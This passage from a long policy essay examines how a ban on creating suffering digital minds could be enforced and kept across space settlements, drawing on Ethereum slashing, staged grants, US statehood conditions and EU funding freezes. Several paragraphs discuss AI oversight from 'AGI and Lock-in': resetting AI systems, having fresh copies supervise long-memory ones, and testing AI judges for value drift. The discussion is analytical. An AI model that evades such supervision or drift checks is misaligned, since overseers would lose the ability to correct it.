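Many people already post bonds that strangers can make them forfeit. Ethereum is a public ledger of transactions that no single company or government controls. Computers called validators take turns adding entries and vote on which to accept. A validator's owner deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and loses some of it if the validator signs contradictory messages, such as votes for two rival versions of the ledger. This penalty is called slashing.

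*Playing it Safe*, a guide for people who make these deposits, explains that the penalty process starts when another validator spots the contradiction and submits proof. According to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, the offender immediately loses 1/4096 of its balance, then must wait 36 days to leave, losing about another 0.05 ether because it is no longer voting.

Halfway through the wait, an offending validator pays a further penalty that depends on how many others offended at about the same time. The share of its balance that it loses is three times the offenders' share of all deposits. If offenders hold 5 per cent of the deposits, each loses 15 per cent of its balance, and if they hold a third, each loses everything. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* calculates that a validator with 32 ether that offended alone would lose only about 0.008 ether in the first penalty and 0.00009 in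 the further one.

The first penalty used to be much larger. Ethereum's developers raised it from 1/128 of the balance to 1/64 and then 1/32, according to eth2book's *Part 2*. The Pectra upgrade of 2025 then let one validator hold up to 2,048 ether. At 1/32, a mistake by a validator that size would have cost its owner 64 ether, but at 1/4096 it now costs half an ether. The Ethereum researcher mikeneuder explains in a note that the aim is to keep penalties high for serious attacks without scaring people away from combining their deposits.

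In the bond formula, Ethereum has a p close to 1 and a lag of a few weeks, so the amount at risk only has to be slightly larger than the gain. Detection is this reliable because validators sign every vote with a private key, so anyone who sees two conflicting votes signed by the same key can prove the violation. The deposit exists only as an entry on the ledger, so nobody has to seize it physically.

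The sect would sign nothing when it started its hell, so the suffering would leave no signed contradictions. A bond like Ethereum's could punish the narrower offence of lying in official records. If a community signed two different accounts of what one computer did in the same hour, anyone with both accounts could prove the lie. But a computer that the community never declared would not produce contradictory accounts.

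Ethereum's sliding scale would also be a poor way to set penalties for causing suffering. A sect that torments 10^18 minds deserves a severe penalty even if every other community obeys, but the scale would give it a light one. And if a licensing office mistakenly approved a design that suffers, thousands of communities would break the rule at once in good faith, and the scale would give them the heaviest penalties.

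### Releasing a share in parts

A community that plans to cheat may reveal itself early if it begins with a small share. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) models a partnership in which neither side knows whether the other means to cooperate. The partners repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, starting with small stakes and raising them as they learn more.

According to a research summary on Grantome, a site that lists research grants, starting with small stakes helps because a partner who would gain nothing from long cooperation may cheat early, when cheating does little damage. Similarly, countries usually agree to reduce their weapons in phases because a huge agreement made quickly would be disastrous for a country that kept it if the other side cheated.

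In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson found that under the most efficient arrangements, partners who mean to cheat reveal themselves quickly, and well-meaning partners can cooperate however suspicious they are at first. Cheats take longer to reveal themselves when the partners can renegotiate. An assembly that wanted quick results would therefore need to resist pleas to speed up the schedule.

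A small start can also test competence. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies buyers who place a trial order with a supplier in a poorer country to find out whether it can handle a large project. Similarly, a community might intend to keep the rule but create suffering by mistake, and a small first share would limit the damage.

But a patient cheat can wait for a larger share. Suppose a sect can cheat only once and its gain is proportional to the share it holds. If the share grows faster than the sect discounts the future, the sect gains more by waiting. To prevent this with δ at 0.99, the share could grow by only about 1 per cent a year, so going from a hundredth of a galaxy to a whole one would take about 460 years. If the sect didn't discount the future at all, it would wait however slowly the share grew. Watson's partners may also cheat early because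 each fears the other will cheat first, but a sect dealing with an honest assembly has no such fear.

The last part of a staged grant is a problem even for communities with little to gain by cheating. Suppose the historians receive their share, worth 100, in four parts. If they cheat after receiving a part, they gain a tenth of its value but have a 50 per cent chance of losing all the later parts. Under the rule, those later parts are worth nine-tenths of their full value to them. The table leaves out discounting and assumes that nobody can take back a part once the historians have it.

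| Part just released | Still to come | Gain from cheating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.1 | 44.6 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.9 | 40.5 |
| 30 | 60 | 3 | 27 |
| 60 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The historians have good reason to obey until they receive the last part of the grant, but no reason afterwards. A bond worth 12, held after that, would outweigh a gain of 6 from cheating only if the historians expected to get it back. If the assembly returned it after a fixed period, they could cheat the next day. The assembly would do better to hold the bond permanently and pay them an income from it for as long as they obeyed, since this would amount to a staged grant with no last part until the resources ran out.

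### Utah, Oklahoma and Arizona

American territories had to meet conditions set by Congress before they could become states. Utah first applied in 1849, and Congress refused it for more than forty years, largely because of Mormon polygamy. In 1887 Congress also dissolved the Church's legal corporation and ordered much of its property confiscated. Three years later the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members not to enter marriages that the law forbade. Congress returned some of the property in 1893 and more in 1896, so the property worked much like a bond, although the Church had never agreed to post one.

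An 1894 law let Utah join the Union if its constitution declared plural marriages "forever prohibited" in a clause that the state could not repeal without US consent. Utah became a state in January 1896. Some Mormon Church leaders kept living with their existing plural wives, and some secretly approved new plural marriages.

Congress had governed the territory directly. It had much less power over a state, but it could still decide who sat in Congress. In 1900 the House refused to seat B. H. Roberts, a polygamist whom Utah had elected. The Senate then held hearings for about three years on Reed Smoot, a Church leader with one wife, before letting him stay in 1907. During the hearings, the Church again renounced new plural marriages, and it later expelled people who entered them. Utah still has the clause in its constitution, but in 2020 its legislature reduced bigamy between consenting adults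 from a felony to an infraction, the lowest class of offence.

In *Coyle v. Smith* (1911), the Supreme Court limited what Congress could demand of a state after it had joined the Union. Oklahoma had accepted a condition that its capital would stay in Guthrie until 1913, but it moved the capital to Oklahoma City in 1910. The Court sided with Oklahoma by seven votes to two, holding that new states join as equals of the old ones, which could choose their own capitals. Congress can still enforce a condition that it could impose on any state through ordinary law, such as a rule about trade between states.

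An entry condition can lose its effect once the entrant is admitted, as happened with Arizona. In 1911 President William Howard Taft refused to admit Arizona as a state while its constitution let voters remove judges. Arizona dropped the provision, became a state in February 1912 and restored the provision that November.

An assembly that promised newcomers equal standing would have the same difficulty with a ban that applied only to the sect. A ban on tormenting minds that also applied to the founding communities would be consistent with the reasoning in *Coyle*, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

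### Hungary and the European Union

The European Union also has more power over applicants than over members. Any member can veto an applicant that falls short on democracy or human rights. Hungary satisfied the EU and joined in 2004, so the other governments can now suspend its voting rights only if they unanimously agree that it has seriously and persistently violated the EU's values. They have never suspended any member's voting rights.

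The EU has some leverage over countries after they join because it keeps paying them. A regulation in force since 2021 lets member governments withhold money when breaches of the rule of law put the EU's budget at risk. At the end of 2022, they froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary over concerns about corruption, according to European Newsroom.

Deciding how much to freeze was difficult. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed withholding 65 per cent of the money in the programmes concerned. When governments asked how much of that related to each missing reform, the Commission said it could not yet measure the effect on the budget precisely (Council of the EU, 2022). The governments settled on 55 per cent (Il Foglio, *Funds released to Hungary*, 2026).

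The frozen money also had deadlines. Fortune (2025) reported that Hungary permanently lost €1.04 billion at the end of 2024, the first such loss that the EU had enforced. Hungary lost just over €1 billion more a year later. Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026) reports that the economy minister, Márton Nagy, says the EU will eventually release everything, while his colleague Tibor Navracsics says Hungary will lose the money. A government that expects to receive the money anyway has little reason to change its behaviour.

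The EU had given Nagy some grounds for optimism. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported that the Commission released these other funds in December 2023, after Hungary passed judicial reforms. The decision came a day before a summit at which Hungary could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *The €35 billion Hungary lost while Orbán picked fights with Brussels* reports that the European Parliament called it a political deal and not a verified milestone. A powerful community could similarly get its bond back by threatening to obstruct something the assembly wanted.

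Hungary made most of the remaining reforms only after voters replaced Viktor Orbán's government in 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, amended more than 100 laws, and on 13 October the EU released the remaining €4.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). About a third of the original sum had already expired. The loss may have helped Magyar, who campaigned on recovering EU funds, but Orbán had given up more than €2 billion without meeting the EU's conditions. If the sect's settlement had no opposition, outsiders could not expect a change of government there.

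Students and researchers were also penalised for their government's conduct. The EU had restricted many Hungarian universities' access to its exchange and research programmes, and Xinhua reports that full participation might not resume until spring 2027.

In May, the Commission's president said that progress on academic freedom would unlock another €2.2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026). In November, the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for up to €10 billion from a separate recovery fund. The remaining condition was a report on tax rules. If Hungary doesn't fully meet it, the Commission will reduce the payment in proportion, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. This is fairer than withholding all the money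 for a small failure, but it requires conditions that can be divided into parts.

The EU's leverage also depends on its members wanting to keep it. Il Foglio reports that Italy's government wants to drop rule-of-law conditions from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

### What could serve as a bond between stars

Money would make a poor bond for distant settlers because they would have almost nowhere to spend it. A settler in Andromeda who ordered something from Earth would wait at least 5 million years for it.

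Using a community's own galaxy as the bond raises a different problem. If defenders have the advantage, nobody can take the galaxy from a community that already lives there. If outsiders occupy it instead, the community can't make them hand it over, however well it behaves. The bond would have to be held by somebody both sides trusted and neither controlled.

A resident enforcer might be suitable to hold the bond. It could control a neighbouring star, or some of the solar collectors around the settlement's own star, and supply the energy as long as the community obeyed. It could cut off the supply soon after finding a violation. An enforcer strong enough to guard the bond could probably also stop crimes, but the bond would still deter those that end before the enforcer finds them, such as an hour of torment on a hidden computer.

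If no enforcer lives in the community, the assembly could use as leverage something the community values wherever it happens. For example, people who want the universe to contain as many choirs as possible might care about choirs in other galaxies. Other communities could run those choirs for them and stop if they learned of a violation. The people who wanted the choirs would need evidence that they existed, so they, like the assembly, would have to find a way to check what happens in another galaxy. This penalty would not deter settlers who cared only about their own descendants.

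Whoever holds a bond, like an enforcer, must not profit when the bond is forfeited. Ethereum mostly ensures this by destroying the ether that offenders lose, although it pays a small reward for including proof of an offence in the ledger. An assembly could leave a forfeited star unused. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so if the assembly learned after a thousand years that it had convicted an innocent community, it could still return the star with nearly all of its energy left.

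## Keeping and changing a rule over very long times

A ban on creating minds that suffer would have to last longer than any government has. The smallest stars shine for trillions of years, and a settlement around one could last as long, so a ban that lapsed after ten thousand years would leave nearly all of the settlement's future unprotected. But if nobody could ever change the ban, any mistake in it would last as long as the ban did.

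### Copies, judges and resets

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution could faithfully pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

The wording of a rule is the easiest part to preserve. If a computer keeps several copies, it can correct an accidental change in one by comparing it with the others and restoring the majority version. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing in a given year, and machines compare 21 copies and repair them every year. A text of a billion binary digits would then have less than one chance in a million of acquiring a lasting error in a trillion years. This assumes that errors are independent,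 but a meteor that hit the building would destroy every copy in it, so the institution would keep copies in many distant places.

A rule's wording can't settle every new case, however. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology, because they left too little evidence of their views. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing whole minds as judges, which could be software copies of human brains or AI systems that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders. If somebody invented a new kind of digital mind, for example, the institution would start up a fresh copy of the judge, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. It could also brief many copies, each with the arguments in a different order, and let them discuss the case.

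The institution could frequently reset most of its systems to a thoroughly tested state. It can't reset an enforcer every day, because an enforcer needs to remember what the settlement is doing. But less experienced copies could supervise the systems that need long memories and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.

Some of these safeguards might break the rule they are meant to protect. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets and some of the tests would be seriously unethical if done to humans, and that AI systems might matter morally too. An institution that put an AI judge through a thousand simulated emergencies to test its loyalty, then erased it, might be creating minds that suffer. The paper suggests that engineers may be able to design systems that such treatment doesn't harm, but the institution would need to know which systems those were.

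### Drift and learning

The argument is about what is feasible, not what anyone will do. It assumes that people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, and that the institution starts with military and economic power that nobody can challenge. A resident enforcer is supposed to have that kind of power within its own settlement.

Past regimes fell because of invasions, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders. Hitler's Reich, which was meant to last a thousand years, lasted 12. Finnveden and his co-authors think these causes would matter much less to a dominant institution run by machines that don't age. But removing ageing might not add much stability by itself. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer.

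They are less sure that the machines would keep the same goals while learning new things. Error correction protects stored data, but a mind can still change when it correctly processes something new. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and beliefs, and the values of AI systems might be too. A goal also depends on the concepts used to state it. A judge that learned what "pain" means by studying animals might come to understand the word differently after meeting a mind that had nothing like nerves.

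*AGI and Lock-in* reports no credible objection to total stability, but also no argument that rules out every source of drift. Leaving aside alien civilisations, the paper judges it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. It expresses more confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society there could stop changing.

One of their tests for drift is to describe an experienced judge's conclusions to a fresh copy of it. If the copy is confident that the judge has abandoned a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats the judge as compromised. This would catch a judge that the sect had talked into permitting its hell, but it might also catch one that had spent centuries studying digital minds and discovered that the founders' test for suffering was wrong. A very cautious institution could go further and keep its judges away from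 any argument that might change their values, or stop philosophical research altogether.

### Small risks that add up

A rule with even a tiny chance of ending each year will probably end eventually. If that yearly chance is k, the rule lasts about 1/k years on average, and its chance of surviving t years is about exp(−kt). With k at one in a million, the rule would last a million years on average. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, k would have to be about one in ten trillion.

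That calculation assumes a constant risk. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could start out modestly stable and become more so over time. If the yearly risk starts at one in a thousand and halves every century, the risks add up to a finite total, and the rule has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting forever. But the risk can't keep halving if part of it comes from something the institution can't control, such as unknown physics or aliens. If that part were one in a trillion each year, the rule would still probably end within a few trillion years.

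### Mistakes that become permanent

The better an institution is at preserving a rule, the longer it preserves the founders' mistakes. If the founders wrongly believed that a certain kind of computer couldn't suffer, their judges could go on approving it while such computers suffered across whole galaxies. If the founders banned a harmless kind of mind, nobody could ever live as one.

Correcting a flawed definition very slowly is far better than never correcting it. Suppose the founders' definition of suffering misses a fifth of the expected harm. The escape rate is then at least 0.2 for as long as the definition lasts. If the settlement lasts a billion years, the harm is spread evenly over that time, and people correct the definition after the first million years, the mistake adds only 0.0002 to the overall escape rate.

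The founders could also be wrong about which goods matter. That would make the risk of majority bans, which Moorhouse and MacAskill warn about in their essay for Forethought, more serious. Suppose nine communities would each gain 1 unit of value from a ban on strange new kinds of mind, and a tenth would lose 60. The ban passes by nine votes to one, although it does more harm than good. If the ban can be changed, the tenth community might later persuade or pay the others to lift it.

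Founders might reply that people have already learned a great deal about morality, since so many now accept liberal values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this acceptance is weak evidence of moral learning. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people would probably regard the change as progress.

This is a reason to put off writing the final code until people know more, but waiting may make agreement harder. Many people today mainly want things that a small share of the universe could provide, so they might readily accept limits on distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that once such people are very rich, their remaining wants may be harder to satisfy, because they could value each extra galaxy as much as the last.

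### Amendments at the speed of light

Forethought would let its enforcers accept updates from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the enforcers in every star system would change their policies.

Such a vote could take millions of years. If officials on Earth invited Andromeda to vote, the proposal would take 2.5 million years to arrive, the ballots would take as long to come back, and the result would take as long again to reach Andromeda. By then, 7.5 million years after somebody proposed the law, the people there might have little in common with those who had voted.

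Settlements would also live under different versions of the rule. A settlement 1,000 light-years from Earth would learn of each amendment at least 1,000 years after Earth adopted it. People who wanted to avoid an amendment could delay its arrival by travelling away from Earth. If their ship is 100 light-years away when Earth sends the message, and keeps moving away at 99 per cent of light speed, the message takes 10,000 years to reach them.

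Some settlers would never hear of an amendment. Suppose settlers leave now at half the speed of light, and Earth sends an amendment when they arrive at their new galaxy. Because space is expanding, the message can reach them only if that galaxy is now within about 5.3 billion light-years of Earth. Only about 30 per cent of the galaxies they could settle are that close.

If more than one assembly can amend the rule, their messages will arrive in different orders in different places. Suppose an assembly on Earth bans a design in the same year that another assembly 100 light-years away permits it. If enforcers follow whichever message reached them last, those near Earth will end up permitting the design and those near the other assembly will end up banning it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that separated civilisations could carry identical instructions for settling their differences. For example,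 every enforcer might apply the stricter version until the two assemblies agree.

A forged amendment would spread as fast as a real one, and so would an amendment from an assembly that the sect had captured. A correction sent 50 years later would reach every settlement in the galaxy 50 years after the forgery did, however far away. If enforcers waited a century before applying any amendment, a cancellation would arrive in time everywhere, provided that somebody honest discovered the forgery within a century and still had the power to cancel it.

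Because some new bans would be too urgent to delay that long, the assembly could apply the delay only to amendments that loosen the rule and let new prohibitions take effect at once. A faction that controlled the assembly might then ban its rivals' choirs, but people could lift that ban later, whereas they could never undo a century of torment. Even in an emergency, the assembly should only pause the digital minds it bans and keep their data, in case the ban turns out to be a mistake.

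### How *AI 2040* would revise its code

Forethought refers readers to the space governance supplement of *AI 2040 Plan A* for ways to choose and revise the code. Besides votes, markets and advice from superintelligent AI, the supplement suggests releasing the resources of space in stages. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the essay which proposes banning the sale of shares, says that under this plan people might receive 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. The essay's own, similar proposal is to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first and leave each more distant shell to a later competition or civic process. Its main concern is inequality, but it adds that several rounds would let people fix problems between rounds.

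Staged release would also help with mistakes about suffering. If people discovered in year 500 that the code had missed a class of suffering minds, they could attach a better rule to the 80 per cent of resources not yet released. The owners of the first 20 per cent would still be under the old rule, unless they had agreed at the start to accept amendments.

Votes on a revised code would need protection against copying. A reader of the essay objected that people could clone themselves to claim more in later rounds, and a digital community could likewise copy its members to win a vote. The author suggested counting all the clones of one person as a single entity. This is easy at first, but two clones might disagree about everything after a thousand years of separate life.

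### People who never agreed

The settlers who accept a rule in exchange for a share can bind themselves, but it is less clear that they can bind their descendants. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. Using tables of life expectancy, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements made by earlier generations, some of them paid for with debt, and that laws that kept expiring would leave everyone unsure of their property rights.

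Madison's reply applies to later generations in a settlement, who inherit a galaxy that their ancestors received on certain terms. But people born there didn't agree to those terms, and may be unable to escape the rule if every probe carries an enforcer.

Later generations' lack of consent doesn't matter much for the ban on torment itself. The law against murder applies to people from birth without their agreement, and a simulated sinner never agreed to be tormented. Consent matters more for rules that restrict people who have harmed nobody, such as licences, inspections and limits on new designs. Later generations therefore have a strong claim to a vote on how the assembly enforces the ban, but a much weaker claim to abolish it.

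Founders might also try to prevent their descendants from changing their minds. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one participant predicted that some religious believers would tell their AI assistants to "keep me faithful to X", and that others would copy them to show their loyalty. Another thought few people would do this, and doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years. The second participant suggested a global rule against permanent commitments by people who didn't understand what they were giving up. This rule would protect adults about to make such a commitment, but not a digital child whose maker had built the commitment in.

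### Covenants and eternity clauses

Property law has long dealt with promises that bind later owners. In 1808 a man named Tulk sold the garden in London's Leicester Square to a buyer who promised to keep it free of buildings. A later owner, Moxhay, knew of the promise but wanted to build there. In 1848 a court stopped him, and the square still has its garden.

Covenants have also preserved injustice. Many American deeds once barred owners from ever selling or renting to Black families, and courts enforced these terms until the Supreme Court forbade it in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948). English law now lets a tribunal cancel or change a covenant that has become obsolete.

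Some constitutions contain clauses that nobody may amend, but these clauses lose their force if the whole constitution is replaced, which happens often. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts a constitution's life expectancy at 19 years. In 1884 France's parliament banned proposals to change the republican form of government, but in 1940 it gave Marshal Pétain full powers to write a new constitution, and he ended the republic. Germany's ban on amending away the protection of human dignity has lasted since 1949.

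Courts can also remove a clause by interpreting it. The Honduran constitution of 1982 barred presidents from a second term and forbade anyone to amend that provision. In 2015 the Supreme Court declared the bar inapplicable, and the president won a second term in 2017. Stored judges loyal to the founders might have resisted the ruling, but they might equally have refused to abandon a racial covenant.

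This history covers a few centuries at most, so it provides little evidence about what machines could preserve for a million years. But it does show that even a rule declared permanent needs people or institutions that will keep enforcing it when powerful people want it gone.

### Expiry dates

The US Constitution once protected a serious wrong with a temporary clause that nobody could amend. The clause stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Congress banned the trade from January 1 of that year, the earliest date allowed, though slavery itself continued for decades.

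MacAskill, writing for Forethought, recommends making new global governance arrangements "explicitly temporary". An expiry date forces people to reconsider a rule, but it also changes what a minority can block. Suppose changing or renewing a rule needs the support of two-thirds of communities. If the ban continues by default, just over a third of them can keep a mistaken ban forever. If it expires by default, the same number can end a good one by refusing to renew it. An assembly that feared torment more than lost opportunities would therefore give the ban no expiry date, but set one for details such as the tests for suffering and the list of approved designs. It would have to make sure that people already running on an approved design didn't die when the approval expired.

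A more basic problem with Forethought's suggested switch-off date for its enforcers is that, as Forethought concedes, it would not prevent suffering. If lives were spread evenly over ten trillion years and the enforcers stopped after 150 billion, when galaxies had lost contact with each other, 98.5 per cent of people would be free from surveillance but would also have no protection.

If the enforcers stayed on instead, each isolated group of galaxies would need its own way of amending the rule, since no updates could reach it from outside. The assembly would have to hand over the power to amend it well before contact ended, while it could still see how each group used that power and send a correction.
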